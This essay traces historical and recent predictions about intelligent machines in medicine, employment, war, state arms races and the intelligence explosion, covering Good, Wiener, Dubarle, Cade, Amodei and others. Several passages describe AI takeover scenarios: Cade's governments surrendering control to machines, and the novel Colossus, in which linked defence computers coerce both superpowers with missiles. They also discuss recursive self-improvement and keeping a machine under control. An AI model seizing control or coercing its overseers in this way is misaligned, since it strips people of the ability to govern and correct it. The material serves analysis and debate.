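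Tuberculosis is a good test because doctors have been able to cure it since the early 1950s, when they learned to combine drugs to keep the bacteria from becoming resistant to any one of them. It still kills over a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries. Some of those who die have resistant strains, which call for better science. But many others lack a diagnosis, a clinic within reach, or the money and support to keep taking pills for six months, and an intelligent machine in a laboratory would not provide these.

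One reply is that a clever enough invention makes delivery easier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could do for the world if everything goes right. Malaria is hard to eradicate because patients need treatment every time they catch it, so a vaccine taken only once would make the work much easier. Rosenberg made a more modest version of this point. Programs that hold a specialist's knowledge could stand in for specialists in remote places or in emergencies such as poisoning, and one distinguished physician was spending years putting his knowledge into such a program.

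Smallpox supports this reply up to a point, because the disease lasted so long partly for lack of intelligence and partly for lack of will. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but smallpox survived until the 1970s. The campaign that eradicated it succeeded partly because health workers stopped trying to vaccinate everybody and instead looked for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This more intelligent way of delivering the vaccine saved a great deal of vaccine and effort. But the campaign also needed governments on both sides of the Cold War to pay for it and cooperate.

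The argument is weaker for hunger. At the start of the 1960s the US government was storing more than a billion bushels of wheat, which it had acquired to keep farm prices up. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists and writers that included the socialist Michael Harrington, put the number of Americans living in poverty at about 38 million, almost a fifth of the nation. The committee had no doubt that computers and automatic machinery could abolish poverty at home and abroad, but it said the economy had no adequate way to make this happen. Poor families could have eaten the surplus wheat without any new discovery. They needed money or a law, and in 1964 Congress passed a law that made food stamps permanent.

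Amodei's best evidence on the other side is that several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. He attributes this partly to a few good decisions by economic planners, such as promoting exports, and thinks an AI system might match or improve on their choices. But those planners worked for governments that took their advice. Good's machines could also only make suggestions, which is why he wanted to put them in impressive boxes.

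Manufactured intelligence might also speed up medicine less than Good expected, because some clinical trials cannot be shortened. A trial of a new tuberculosis treatment may need six months for the course of drugs and another year to see whether the disease comes back. Even a machine that ran a million times as fast as a brain would have to wait eighteen months for the result, so no level of intelligence would allow giant strides every month with a treatment like this.

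Some of Good's contemporaries saw that there might be such limits. An editor's note to Good's essay said that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence might make slow progress on some problems, and that human scientists might get useful clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research. A December 1964 article in Caltech's magazine argued that the main obstacle was society's failure to keep up with technology. It said the adjustment would be a tough job even if the "top brains of mankind" supervised every application of science full-time.

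### The dispute over jobs

Wiener had worried about automation's effect on work since before AI had a name. In 1949 a large company asked him whether it should go into automatic control equipment. His technical advice would have been to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it control the machinery. Sensors would report the machinery's position back to the computer so it could correct its own work. But he turned the company down because he expected the result to be "the factory without employees" and, under existing industrial arrangements, disastrous unemployment.

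On 13 August 1949, Wiener explained all this in a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He saw that his refusal alone would achieve little, since other people would soon have the same ideas. So he proposed that the unions either take part in making the machines and secure the profits for labour, or try to have the ideas suppressed. He promised to support either course without payment.

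Wiener argued that any worker who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour, "whether the slaves are human or mechanical". If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person two dollars for it. In an essay from the same year, he warned that a routine factory worker might become "not worth hiring at any price". The essay remained unpublished for decades, and the journalist John Markoff later brought it to light.

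He guessed that a critical situation would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace the workers it lost to the army. Time's *Science Come the Revolution* reported that people had dismissed him as an alarmist. The Korean War began ten months after the letter, and American unemployment fell to about 3%. This is weak evidence against his guess, because he was thinking of a much larger war. A news story reproduced on the blog Afflictor reports that he spoke of a war with Russia.

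Economists soon cited Wiener as a cautionary example. In Chicago Booth's *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, a 1965 lecturer recalled a mathematician, evidently Wiener, who had predicted in 1949 "a decade or more of ruin and despair". The lecturer answered that civilian employment had risen from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955. But 1955 was too early to test Wiener's letter, which put the crisis between 1959 and 1969. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* gives a fairer test. Wiener was right about factory jobs, since from the 1960s more than a million American factory workers lost theirs to automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's own union. But he was wrong about the whole economy, where unemployment did not rise to match.

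The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution made the case again in March 1964, in more economic detail. It called the combination of computers and self-regulating machines "cybernation". The committee argued that most people get the money to buy goods from their jobs. When machines replace workers, those workers buy less, so firms sell less and need even fewer workers. Factories then stand partly idle while people go without goods the factories could make.

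To support this, the committee said that a durable machine might cost only a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced, and that private industry had, through its own efforts, created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs the economy added between 1957 and 1962. It estimated that more than eight million people wanted work but did not have it, twice the official number. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, rather than slow automation down. It expected many people to take up teaching, learning and other work that the market neglected. In its covering letter, the committee warned that without such policies the nation would fall into "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

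A contributor to The New York Review of Books objected that spectacular examples prove little. Automation had plainly removed many jobs in printing and coal mining, but the committee needed to show its effect on the whole economy. A later exchange in the same publication anticipated the findings of a presidential commission, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Experts had told the commission that any technology not yet in use was unlikely to have a substantial effect on the economy before 1975. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and Reuther, to whom Wiener had addressed his warning.

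Simon's own dispute was with the economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed his book in March 1966. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes Heilbroner's central objection. If incomes kept growing as Simon assumed, the average family would have $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 by 2066, and Heilbroner thought people would stop wanting more long before then. This matters because jobs depend on demand. When each worker produces twice as much, everyone can stay in work if customers want twice as much, but if they want no more than before, half the workers are enough.

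Simon replied in May that unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determine how many people have jobs. He also had great respect for people's ability to find sensible ways to spend $112,000, given a little warning. He expected the world's economic problems for the next generation to be ones of scarcity, and argued that the "bogeyman of automation" distracted people from poverty, population and nuclear weapons.

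Simon was right that demand showed no sign of reaching a limit, and sixty years later it still has not reached one. But the low unemployment of 1966 was weaker evidence than he suggested, because Congress had cut taxes and the Vietnam War was expanding. The committee had already pointed out that military spending was holding up employment. Both sides agreed that institutions matter, but the committee thought the existing ones would fail, while Simon trusted markets to make most of the adjustment.

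Simon's reply also does not answer Wiener's point about wages. Comparative advantage may leave people with something useful to do, but that work may not pay enough to live on. An owner whose machines are busy typing may hire a man to dig the garden, but will not pay him more than it would cost to have another machine dig it, and that limit falls as machines become cheaper. Past automation did not test this, because people moved to tasks that machines could not do at all.

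### Amodei's version of the promises

Amodei's essay covers disease, mental health, poverty, peace and work. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and he tried to describe the five to ten years after it arrives.

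| Subject | Earlier claims | Amodei, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Good: machines eliminate it | Cures or prevention for most diseases, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten |
| Population | Good: too many people | Lifespans of about 150 years, and less strain on pensions and health care |
| Poverty | Triple Revolution committee: machines could abolish it if everyone had a right to an income | Hope for rapid growth in poor countries, with less confidence |
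| Peace | Good: a possible route to world government | No strong reason to think AI favours peace |
| Work | Simon: markets adjust; Wiener: disaster for labour | Jobs continue for a time, then the economy needs a new design |

Amodei's main advance on Good is a theory of what limits intelligence. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, and the answer depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence and lists five things that can hold it back: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. A cancer cure might take some minimum time to develop, however clever its inventor is.

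He still thinks that biology would benefit greatly. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and the same few researchers often make several of them. His favourite example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see this use for it. He infers that the delay came from a lack of ingenuity, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He allows that the gain might be larger, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time.

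In the 1980s, biologists had noticed the sequences now called CRISPR only as odd repeats in bacterial DNA. They did not show that the repeats were part of an immune system until 2007, after years of sequencing and experiments, and gene editing followed about five years later. A better thinker might have shortened the wait considerably, but biologists spent much of it collecting the data that the idea depended on.

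Clinical trials are another likely delay. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months because the vaccines worked so well. This is a good argument about powerful treatments, but the vaccine trials were also quick because so many volunteers were exposed to the virus. Trials of drugs for slowly progressing diseases lack that advantage.

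On poverty, Amodei concedes much of what the Triple Revolution committee said about distribution. He distinguishes inventing a cure from ridding the world of a disease, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is less sure about incomes, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust are obstacles. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would rise to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level, and population growth would make reaching it take longer.

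Amodei is least certain about work. Like Simon, he expects comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and become more productive. He differs from Simon in thinking that AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects jobs. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution, and he speculates about an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people. These ideas are much vaguer than the proposal Albus made in 1976, when such machines hardly existed.

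### Statements and evidence since 2024

Leaders of AI companies have continued to make both hopeful and alarming forecasts. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. A month later Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he wrote that his earlier essay had pictured a civilization that had already dealt with the risks, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive.

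The medical evidence is encouraging but small in scale. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biologists use it widely, but knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a treatment. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, lung capacity improved over twelve weeks in the group on the highest dose and declined slightly in the placebo group. Insilico says it took about eighteen months to go from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug. Early tests in people then took roughly three years, and larger trials have to follow. Testing that takes longer than design is consistent with Amodei's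 list of limits, and the overall pace is far slower than giant strides every month.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours, and reported in 2025 that AI chatbots had had no measurable effect on either by the end of 2024. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in those occupations had kept their jobs. Both results can be true, because a company can stop hiring beginners without changing anything for its existing staff. Similarly, heavy job losses among car workers in the 1960s barely showed in the national figures. Amodei predicted a much larger effect, and his five-year forecast runs until 2030.

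## Machines as a cure for war and as a cause of it

Good expected intelligent machines to change relations between states as well as medicine and work. In 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were threatening each other with nuclear weapons, he wrote that the first such machines they built might end the conflict. Other writers of the time expected governments to use intelligent machines to control their own people, or to race to build them for fear of coming second.

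### One machine under the United Nations

Good observed that committees are slow because their members have to talk to each other. Machines could exchange information so quickly that they would act as one. If the links were tight enough, he thought, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict.

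Good expected that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this "a possible route to world government" and added "Oracles of the world unite!", so he was at least half joking.

Good's argument is weakest where he writes "presumably". Fast communication helps two negotiators find any bargain that both prefer, but it doesn't give them the same aims. A machine that American engineers built to serve American interests would have reason to merge only on terms that served those interests. Elsewhere in the essay, Good admitted a similar difficulty, that a selfish machine might be unwilling to design a better one to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. That would not settle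 a merger between two selfish machines, since each would try to be the one that grew.

United Nations control also had a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the most dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The Americans offered to give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted them to destroy the bombs first and refused to give up its veto over the punishment of violators, and the plan failed. Good did not explain why a country that had paid for an intelligent machine would be more willing to hand it over.

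In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace". The name seems to reverse "push-button war", a common phrase for war with guided missiles. The abstract describes the proposal only as based on computerized international cooperation. This could mean a shared machine like the one he wanted in 1962, or something much weaker, such as a common store of data.

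McCarthy's hope was more modest, because it left the decisions to governments. He prepared a speech for a 1972 conference at Lake Como on the social effects of machine intelligence, predicting that AI would help people understand the consequences of alternative policies much better. Powell, who reconstructs the meeting from archives, found a related idea in Cordell Green of Stanford's account, which mentioned computer "validation of new policy proposals". The same participants feared "cut-throat competition" between countries in machine intelligence. Michie, who had organised the conference, called for East–West collaboration at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and he wrote privately that it was important to work on "neutral soil".

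### Dubarle's governing machine

The idea of a single machine managing the world's affairs was older than Good's essay. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, was the first to describe it in detail, and it horrified him. He did so in a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, published in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first articles on the new computers in the general press. Hardly any computers existed at the time, and France had none.

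Dubarle based his argument on machines that already worked. Anti-aircraft equipment could predict the probable position of an aircraft whose pilot knew he was under fire, so a machine could make useful predictions about people even when their behavior was uncertain. He imagined a larger machine that collected information on production and markets, combined it with average human psychology, and calculated how a situation would probably develop. A state might then extend the method to all its political decisions.

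He also used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. The state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could make any other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without using violence. Suppose a grain merchant holds back stock, hoping for a higher price. A state that knows how much grain everyone has, and can predict when the merchant will sell, can release its own grain the day before. After a few such losses, the merchant goes bankrupt or does what the plan requires.

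Dubarle thought prediction faced a serious obstacle because people react both to what happens to them and to what others predict about them. If a government announces that bread will run short next month, shoppers buy it today and the shortage comes early. He gave the example of the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if they willingly left the decisions to a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He feared the result would be a world state "worse than hell for every clear mind".

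Dubarle's analysis of what a single world machine would need to work is better than Good's. Good treated world government as a problem of connecting the machines, while Dubarle asked what the people under that government would have to be like and concluded that they would have to be either deceived or obedient. But he soon became less worried. According to Triclot, Dubarle wrote in September 1950 that the means for an effective scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

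Triclot also argues that Dubarle's fear reflected how French engineers thought about computers. Louis Couffignal, the leading French designer, was building a machine modeled on an office full of human calculators. This model made it natural to imagine the state as a very large computer. Couffignal's project failed in 1952.

### Wiener's answer

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics and society. He took it seriously, but he thought the danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use the governing machine to gain more control over everyone else. Leaders might also govern without the machine, by methods just as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities. He argued that the machine would not take control by itself, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth part of a person's independent purpose.

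Wiener thought a sort of governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of groups of officials who made policy by a mechanical method, and he thought it mattered little that its parts were human. Shannon had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be the first step towards one that assessed military situations and chose the best move, and Wiener warned his readers to take the remark seriously. American agencies were applying game theory to war, and he saw strong signs that the Soviet Union was studying it too. He believed the Russians had refined it by taking an opponent's tiredness into account.

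The method itself can make a conflict worse. In the form Wiener described, each side assumes that its opponent is using the best possible strategy for victory. A general who assumes this prepares for the worst. The opposing general sees the preparations and does the same, so both sides become more dangerous even if neither wants a war.

Later French critics of computing returned to the question of who uses the machine. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group opposed to much modern technology, reprinted Dubarle's review in *Règne machinal* (2021), together with a 1980 article from *Le Monde* by Lucien Kalfon. Kalfon reported that the average French person already appeared in 200 computer files, and he thought governing machines would make their owners more effective but no wiser. In its introduction, the group declares that the machine now governs, and points to the codes that people had to scan in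 2021 to enter public places. The example fits Wiener's account better than Dubarle's, because ministers had decided who could enter and the scanners enforced their decision.

In 1950, Wiener had good reason not to fear that machines would take over on their own, because they were still crude. That reason weakens as machines improve, but his warning about rulers using them becomes more serious, since a better machine gives its owner more power.

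### Cade and the race

Dubarle and Wiener worried mainly about what a government could do to people who lacked its machines. In 1966, the British writer C. M. Cade asked what rival governments would do to each other. Muehlhauser quotes Cade's argument at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

Cade thought that building a machine with superhuman intelligence would take a major national effort. A country that had made the effort would want the full benefit, so it would use the machine for major decisions of national policy. Its government would then face what he called an "awful dilemma". It could restrict the information it gave the machine, which would make the machine's decisions worse, or it could in effect surrender control of the country.

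Cade thought competition would keep governments from refusing to build the machine, because any major nation with such an intelligence in charge would quickly rise to world domination. Once one nation built it, the others would have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or be dominated by countries that already had them. He expected the process to end with a single central authority ruling the Earth as a dictator. Good had recommended a similar outcome four years earlier, but with the United Nations in charge.

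D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, has a similar plot. American and Soviet defence computers discover each other and link up, much as Good had imagined. They then use the missiles under their control to make both governments obey.

A small game illustrates Cade's argument, though the numbers are invented and Cade did not put his argument in this form. Two states each choose whether to keep major decisions with people or hand them to a machine. Higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

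| | B keeps decisions with people | B hands them to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps decisions with people** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A hands them to a machine** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If state B keeps its decisions with people, state A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by using a machine. If B uses a machine, A gets 0 by relying on people and 1 by using a machine too. A therefore does better with a machine whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep decisions with people does not solve it on its own, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

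The race is unavoidable only because a state gets more by being the only one to hand over its decisions than it would if both held back. This gain is the difference between 4 and 3 in the table, and world domination in Cade's argument. If handing over alone were worth only 2, perhaps because the machine makes mistakes or its government can no longer correct it, A's best choice would be to keep decisions with people as long as B did too. Either state might still switch out of fear, but with these numbers each should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The remaining problem would be a lack of trust, which is easier to solve than greed.

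Cade himself gave a reason to prefer the lower number. He said that a government that used the machine fully would surrender control of its country to it. The machine would then win world domination instead of the government, and a government that understood this would have much less reason to race. The argument still works if leaders don't understand this, or if they count their machine's victory as their own.

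### What inspection would have to achieve

A verified agreement can stop the race even if Cade was right about the prize. Suppose both states agree to leave decisions to people and admit inspectors. If the inspectors catch a cheat early enough, the other state starts its own machine and both end up with 1. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. With an even chance of detection, cheating yields 2.5 on average, less than the 3 each state gets by keeping the agreement. Cheating remains the worse choice as long as the chance of detection is above one in three.

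So the inspectors do not need to be perfect, but the chance of catching a cheat must rise with the gain from cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 40 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch about 95% of cheats, and do so before the cheat's advantage became decisive. The people most impressed by what intelligent machines could do should therefore demand the strictest inspection.

An agreement that limited the construction of machines would be easier to check than one that limited their use. Cade expected construction to take a major national effort, and a very large project is hard to hide. In the 1970s the two superpowers could check limits on missile launchers largely from satellites. It would be much harder to find out who was really making a government's decisions, because a minister who signs whatever the machine recommends looks the same from outside as one who has thought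 about it.

### Would better information prevent wars?

The strongest support for McCarthy's hope comes from a later theory of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that conflicting interests alone do not explain why states fight. War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful bargain that both would prefer.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 100, a war would cost each of them 20, and A has a 60% chance of winning. A can expect to gain 40 from fighting, and B 20. Any division that gives A between 40 and 80 leaves neither side worse off than a war would. But if each side believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from a war. They would need 120 between them to settle, and the province is worth only 100. A machine that convinced both of the true odds could prevent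 this war.

Some wars have started because a government misjudged how its rival would respond. In 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands because it did not expect Britain to fight for them. A reliable forecast of the British response might have prevented the invasion. But states have reasons to hide their strength and intentions, and a forecasting machine cannot use information that a rival has successfully hidden. If two governments had such machines, they would also use them to mislead each other.

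Other wars are much harder to blame on a mistake about the odds. In 1939 Hitler wanted to destroy Poland as an independent state, and no calculation could have found a bargain that satisfied both him and the Poles. An accurate forecast of Germany's defeat might still have deterred him if he had believed it, but he was used to overruling his generals and probably would not have.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener contrasted "know-how" with "know-what", the ability to decide what one's purposes should be. His example was an American engineer who bought an expensive player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. McCarthy's forecasting machine would predict what each government policy would lead to, but it would not supply know-what. A government that wanted its neighbour's land could use the predictions to choose when to invade.

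Fearon also described wars that happen even when both sides know the odds, because one side cannot credibly promise how it will act later. Here the hope of peace conflicts with Cade's argument. In the example of the disputed province, suppose A will finish a machine next year that makes it certain to win any war. A promises not to use its advantage, but B has no reason to believe this. Next year A could demand the whole province, and B would have to give it up or fight a hopeless war. B can still expect 20 from fighting now, so it may attack before the machine is ready. Better information makes this war more likely, because B attacks when it foresees A's advantage.

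The machines could therefore prevent wars that begin in misjudgement, if the governments share enough information and believe the results. They could not be expected to prevent wars of conquest, and their arrival could itself cause a war if one country were about to get far ahead.

### The United States and China

The race argument is now mostly about the United States and China. Amodei, who saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in powerful AI and keep the necessary chips from its rivals. Once ahead, the coalition would offer the benefits of AI to countries that agreed to support it. The plan rests on Cade's view of the prize and is meant to ensure that democracies win it. It also gives their rivals the same reason for alarm that B had in the example of the province.

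The American and Chinese governments have made some limited agreements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspectors check this, but the commitment may hold anyway, because neither country would gain an obvious advantage by letting a machine launch its missiles.

After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could be very useful if an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. The channel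 reduces the danger of misjudgement, but limiting what either country may build would need a separate agreement and a way to verify it.

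## The intelligence explosion and the last invention

Cade expected the first country with a superhuman machine to quickly dominate the world. This is easier to believe if the machine can design a better machine, which designs a better one still, so that a small lead soon becomes a large one. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. It raises the older question of whether a machine can make anything more complex than itself.

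### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann took up that question in a lecture in Pasadena in 1948 and again in a series at the University of Illinois in 1949. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over millions of years simple organisms have had far more complex descendants. But everyday experience with machines suggested that the answer was no. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need both a complete plan of the product and the equipment to carry out the plan, so it ought to be more complex than the product.

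Von Neumann solved the problem by keeping the plan separate from the builder. His imaginary machine has a constructor, which can build anything from a written description, and a copier, which duplicates descriptions. An operator gives the machine a description of itself. The constructor follows it to build a second constructor and copier, and the copier makes a second description for the new machine. If the operator adds a drill to the description, the new machine has a drill that the first one lacked, and it can build other machines with drills.

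John von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He said that above the threshold, this process could become "explosive".

The argument shows that no law of logic stops machines from producing more complex machines. But a machine that is more complex than its parent isn't necessarily more intelligent, since the added parts could be useless drills. Somebody also has to think of what to add. In evolution, random changes to the description take the place of thought, which is one reason evolution is so slow. Good proposed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could think of the improvements itself.

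### From the lizard to the last invention

Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report for IBM, already describes the whole mechanism. Once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination.

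In his 1962 essay, Good explained how engineers might build a machine capable of designing its own successor. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so he inferred that most of the difficulty lay in matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much as one with a lizard's, and a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. Once people had taught the baby Newton machine how it was built, it could design a larger and far more economical successor.

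Because of Moravec's paradox, evolution's timetable was a poor guide to the order in which engineers would succeed. The step from baby to baby Newton is more plausible, because Newton's brain had much the same structure as everyone else's. That step also matters most for an intelligence explosion, because if the distance from an ordinary mind to a great one is short, machines will not stay at the ordinary level for long.

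Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note he suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and might become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. He preferred simpler explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy, and he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. If one did, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it. He used "explosive" to mean only that progress would be far faster than before, not that it would be infinitely fast.

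The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

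Good used the idea to answer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable, though he gave no calculation, that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent machine, and Bowden's comparison with having a baby would then no longer apply.

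Other AI researchers had similar thoughts. In 1966 Minsky wrote that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had devised programs that could really improve themselves.

### A paper about memory and meaning

The intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph of Good's paper, which is more than fifty pages long. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that neurons which are often active together strengthen their connections until they form a "cell assembly", a group that acts as a unit and can stand for an idea. Good modified this theory by proposing that assemblies are made of smaller groups, called subassemblies. About twenty pages cover assemblies and subassemblies, and about eleven more cover recall, which he treated as a statistical problem.

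Good argued that meaning exists to save effort. Someone who hears a Scot and then a Texan say "bread" hears two different sounds but remembers only the word. A week later, the listener may remember that the shop was out of bread but not the sentence they heard. Good called replacing a messy signal with a simpler one "regeneration". He thought the brain should often keep several possible interpretations, each with its probability, because a listener who decides immediately what each sound is will misunderstand the sentence.

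He needed all this to work out how to build the first machine. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network with many parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and to learn from rewards and punishments as a child does. He thought that if the network was good enough, its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning after all. Apart from the radio transmitters, this describes quite well how companies now build AI systems.

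But the theory of the brain does not support the famous paragraph's argument for an intelligence explosion. The theory concerns the design of the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good wrote that he was in no position to guess what principles later machines would use.

### The argument in three premises

Good's argument needs three premises:

1. Designing intelligent machines is a single skill, and a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity has more of it than they do.
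2. A better designer produces a machine that is a better designer still, and this continues for many generations.
3. Each generation takes less time than the one before.

By Good's definition, the machine is better at designing machines than any person, but thousands of people work together to design a modern computer or AI system. A machine that outdid each of them might still not outdo all of them working together. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* that every earlier intelligence explosion in human history was social, and they expect the next one to be social too.

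One answer is that people can copy a machine, and enough copies could form a society of their own. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many machine researchers one leading company could run on the computers it has today. If the machines matched human experts and cost about as much to run as present systems, the company would have the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it now employs.

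Design also requires many skills, and machines acquire them unevenly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how this could turn an explosion into a "growth spurt". Suppose half the computing cost of training an AI system goes on work that machines can make more efficient, and the other half on work they cannot. Even if machines make their half free, the total cost only halves, and progress then stops until they learn to improve the rest.

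On the other hand, Good described a machine that is better than people at everything, but his argument does not require one. A machine that is very good at AI research may be enough to start the process. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring startling results in mathematics and software, where a computer can quickly check an answer, and much slower progress in messier subjects. Human intelligence would then be "left far behind" only in some fields.

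The start of the second premise is easy to defend. Suppose Good's machine is the best that human engineers can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine that they could not, one better than itself. But the new machine may be only slightly better. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine is better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original.

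The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), a careful reconstruction of Good's argument. He used AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive before long and soon lead to AI+, which will soon lead to AI++. He based the step from each stage to the next on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its makers could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains would not shrink.

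Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with the average person. He thought Turing's ability as a designer was not so far above average, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because Turing also had a Cambridge education, colleagues and the mathematics of the previous fifty years. A person of equal ability in 1736 would not have designed a computer.

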